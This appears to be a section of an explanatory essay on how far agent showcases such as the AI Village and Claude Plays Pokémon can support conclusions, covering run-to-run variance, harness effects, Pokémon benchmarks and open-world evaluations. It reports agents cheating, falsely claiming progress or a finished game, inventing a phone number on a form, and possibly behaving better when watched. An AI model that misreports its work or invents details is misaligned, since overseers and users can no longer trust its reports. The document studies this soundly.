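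Another reader feared that AI companies would use a larger Village as a target for improving their models. Yet another thought that most people would see an agent lost in its own documents and conclude that agents were a dead end, which is the opposite of hype. The discussion's only evidence of how the public reacted was Tekofsky's impression that people with no interest in AI usually said the Village made AI feel real.

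Another reader asked the organisers to show the agents' darker side as well as their charming side. An organiser replied that the team had reported cheating when it saw it, but that most of the agents' behaviour so far had been cooperative and clumsy. The organiser also agreed with a complaint that sympathetic insiders were helping the agents too much. Lighthaven, a venue popular with people who work on AI safety, had declined to host the agents' event, largely because holding it there would have felt fake.

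### What one run can prove

In June 2025, four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that had never existed. This proves that a group of such models can do so, but one run doesn't show how often the same four would do it if restarted from the same point.

Suppose a behaviour has a fixed chance of appearing in each fresh run. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a single run that shows the behaviour rules out only chances below 5 per cent, and a single run that doesn't show it rules out only chances above 95 per cent. Ten runs that all showed it would put the chance above 74 per cent. Bradshaw's demand for at least ten full Pokémon playthroughs therefore looks modest.

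Even the 5 per cent floor holds only if the observer chose the behaviour before looking. The organisers instead write up whatever strikes them in the agents' activity. If there were 1,000 possible oddities, each with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a run, about ten would appear in a typical run, and the organisers would be likely to write about those ten. Observers can also miss rare behaviour. In *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, the organisers say that closer inspection of their data might still reveal agents dropping their goals to serve the group.

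Runs that start identically can diverge. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) compares 13 agents that each spent 30 hours in the same world with the same starting conditions. The agents took up different activities at different times. The Village normally has one copy of each model with one set of memories, so an observer cannot easily tell a trait of Gemini 2.5 Pro from an effect of what it happened to write in its notes.

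The AI-written summaries add errors of their own. In AI Digest's summary of the August 2025 games contest, Claude Opus 4.1 probably won, partly by finishing a game of mahjong solitaire. This appears to repeat the agent's false claim about mahjong. According to AI Digest's notes to the released data, the summarising models have access to the chat but not to the agents' computer sessions, so they can repeat a claim that the screen contradicts.

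A model with the complete record might still give an unreliable count. In *Transect*, Pilditch and Voudouris (2026) warn that AI assistants give researchers so much freedom in classifying behaviour that results are hard to reproduce. For instance, someone counting false reports has to decide whether to include "nearly finished" from an agent that has barely begun, and rewording the model's instructions may change the total. Their software divides a long run into phases and lets the researcher check each interpretation against the transcript. They demonstrated it on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens.

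### Pokémon under controlled conditions

Researchers have tried to turn the Pokémon streams into a proper test. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes *Pokémon Red* among 12 video games. The model has to beat Brock, the first gym leader, and is scored on how many of 12 set story events it triggers on the way. The harness supplies the trainer's location, Pokémon, items and any text on the screen. Researchers can replace the model or a part of the harness, such as the part that reviews past mistakes, and keep everything else the same.

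Across all 12 games and 15 models, Park and colleagues found that proprietary models benefited from more elaborate harnesses, while open-weight models gained little. *Continual Harness* found something similar with its weakest model. So giving every model the same harness doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair, because the harness may suit some models better than others.

Karten and colleagues built a more demanding test around the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*. An agent has to pass 15 milestones, ending with beating the first gym leader, Roxanne. It sees the screen and gets basic data on its Pokémon, but none on items or puzzles. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning adds to the agent's time. Agents that pass every milestone are ranked by time, with the number of actions as a tie-breaker.

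To separate the harness from the model, the researchers described each system by the information it receives, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its play, and any extra training of the model. They then ran five models on one harness, and also held a competition in which teams could build whatever they liked.

| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
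| Heatz, competition winner | 40 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best competition entry in which a language model played | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

The Claude result is the most useful for judging the streams. With the same harness, Sonnet 4.5 took more than three times as long on its slowest run as on its fastest, and these runs covered only the beginning of the game. A viewer who saw one run of Sonnet 4.5 and one of a slightly different model could easily have mistaken luck for a difference between the models.

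The winning team, Heatz, used a language model to break the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error, so the language model planned the run but did not play it. Another team, Deepest, came fifth by time but took the fewest steps, 649 to Heatz's 1,608.

Without a harness, leading models made practically no progress. They also failed with general harnesses made for programming, including Claude Code, although some of the same models succeeded with the Pokémon harness. In the Village, Claude Code had made no obvious difference to Opus 4.5. Both results are consistent with Binksmith's supposition that general harnesses are about equally good and a specialised one is much better at its own task.

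The models in this test date from 2025, and Fable 5 has since finished *FireRed* without a map or a route finder, using a far simpler harness than Karten and colleagues thought necessary. Their test also ends at a point that a human player reaches in less than an hour and a half. Claude's long delays came much later in the game, in places where it had to remember over days or weeks what it had already tried. Studying those delays would still require long runs.

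### In defence of long, messy tests

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends studying a few long tasks in detail. Benchmark scores may overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train a model on any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark. They may also understate it, because an agent can fail over a CAPTCHA unrelated to the ability being tested. In an open-world evaluation, people may help the agent past such obstacles, and researchers read its logs instead of relying on a score.

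Kapoor and colleagues' main argument is that estimating an agent's average performance takes many runs, but finding out what it can do at its best may take only one success. A success that needs luck and a large budget today may soon be common, so it is a useful early warning. They accept that such tests cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do.

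They tried the method by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's own failure, when it could not find login details it had been given. According to the logs, it also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Agents in the Village also lost notes and invented details. Seeing the same problems with a different harness and research team makes it less likely that they are specific to the Village's software.

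Kapoor and colleagues, who include Tekofsky, count both Claude Plays Pokémon and the Village as open-world evaluations. Their survey lists the human role in both as "setup-only". That is wrong for the Village, where viewers solved CAPTCHAs and staff ended the search for a venue. It also conflicts with their own description of the Pokémon run as one with human intervention. These discrepancies suggest that even specialists can lose track of who helped, which supports the paper's advice to record every intervention and the reason for it.

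They also recommend stating in advance what a test measures, publishing logs, watching for problems as they happen, holding rehearsals and reporting costs. The Village does well on logs and costs, but its goals are often too vague to define success in advance. Hershey had a clearer question about Claude, but Anthropic has not disclosed the cost of the stream or published its full harness.

The defence works better for abilities than for habits. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were testing it, reasoning that an app in the store proves the ability whether or not the agent knew. Honesty is different because an agent may behave better when it knows people are watching, and the Village's agents know they are being watched. Testing whether an agent tends to lie also requires measuring how often it lies, which one good example cannot show.

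### What researchers can do with the transcripts

Binksmith announced the release of the Village's data in June 2026 and suggested questions to study, including which agents overstate their success most and how cooperation changes over time. The data includes about 123,000 chat messages, 37,000 computer sessions and 165,000 saved memories, and AI Digest updates it roughly weekly. AI Digest reviews each request for access, and researchers must agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify people in it.

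The release also includes a dated log of changes to the harness, the models and the agents' instructions. Without it, a researcher might mistake the effect of a new tool or a reworded prompt for a change in the agents' character. Simple counts can mislead too. AI Digest's example of what the data can show is that Claude agents have said "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the others combined, but this is weak evidence about style without knowing how much each group wrote.

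Outside studies based on the release were still hard to find in December 2026. The closest is probably floomf2653's account of the unpaid loan, which traces one episode through the Village's recordings. A researcher could do a broader study by picking 400 sessions at random, comparing what the agent reported with the screenshots, and estimating the share of false reports to within about five percentage points.

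That would measure how often agents misreported in this Village, given their memories and the other agents around them. To find out whether they would do so again, someone would have to rerun part of it. At mid-2026 prices, repeating one week ten times would cost about $23,000 in computing and infrastructure. Games and puzzles would be easy to repeat, but a fundraiser would not, because the tenth group of agents would be writing to people who had already heard from the other nine.
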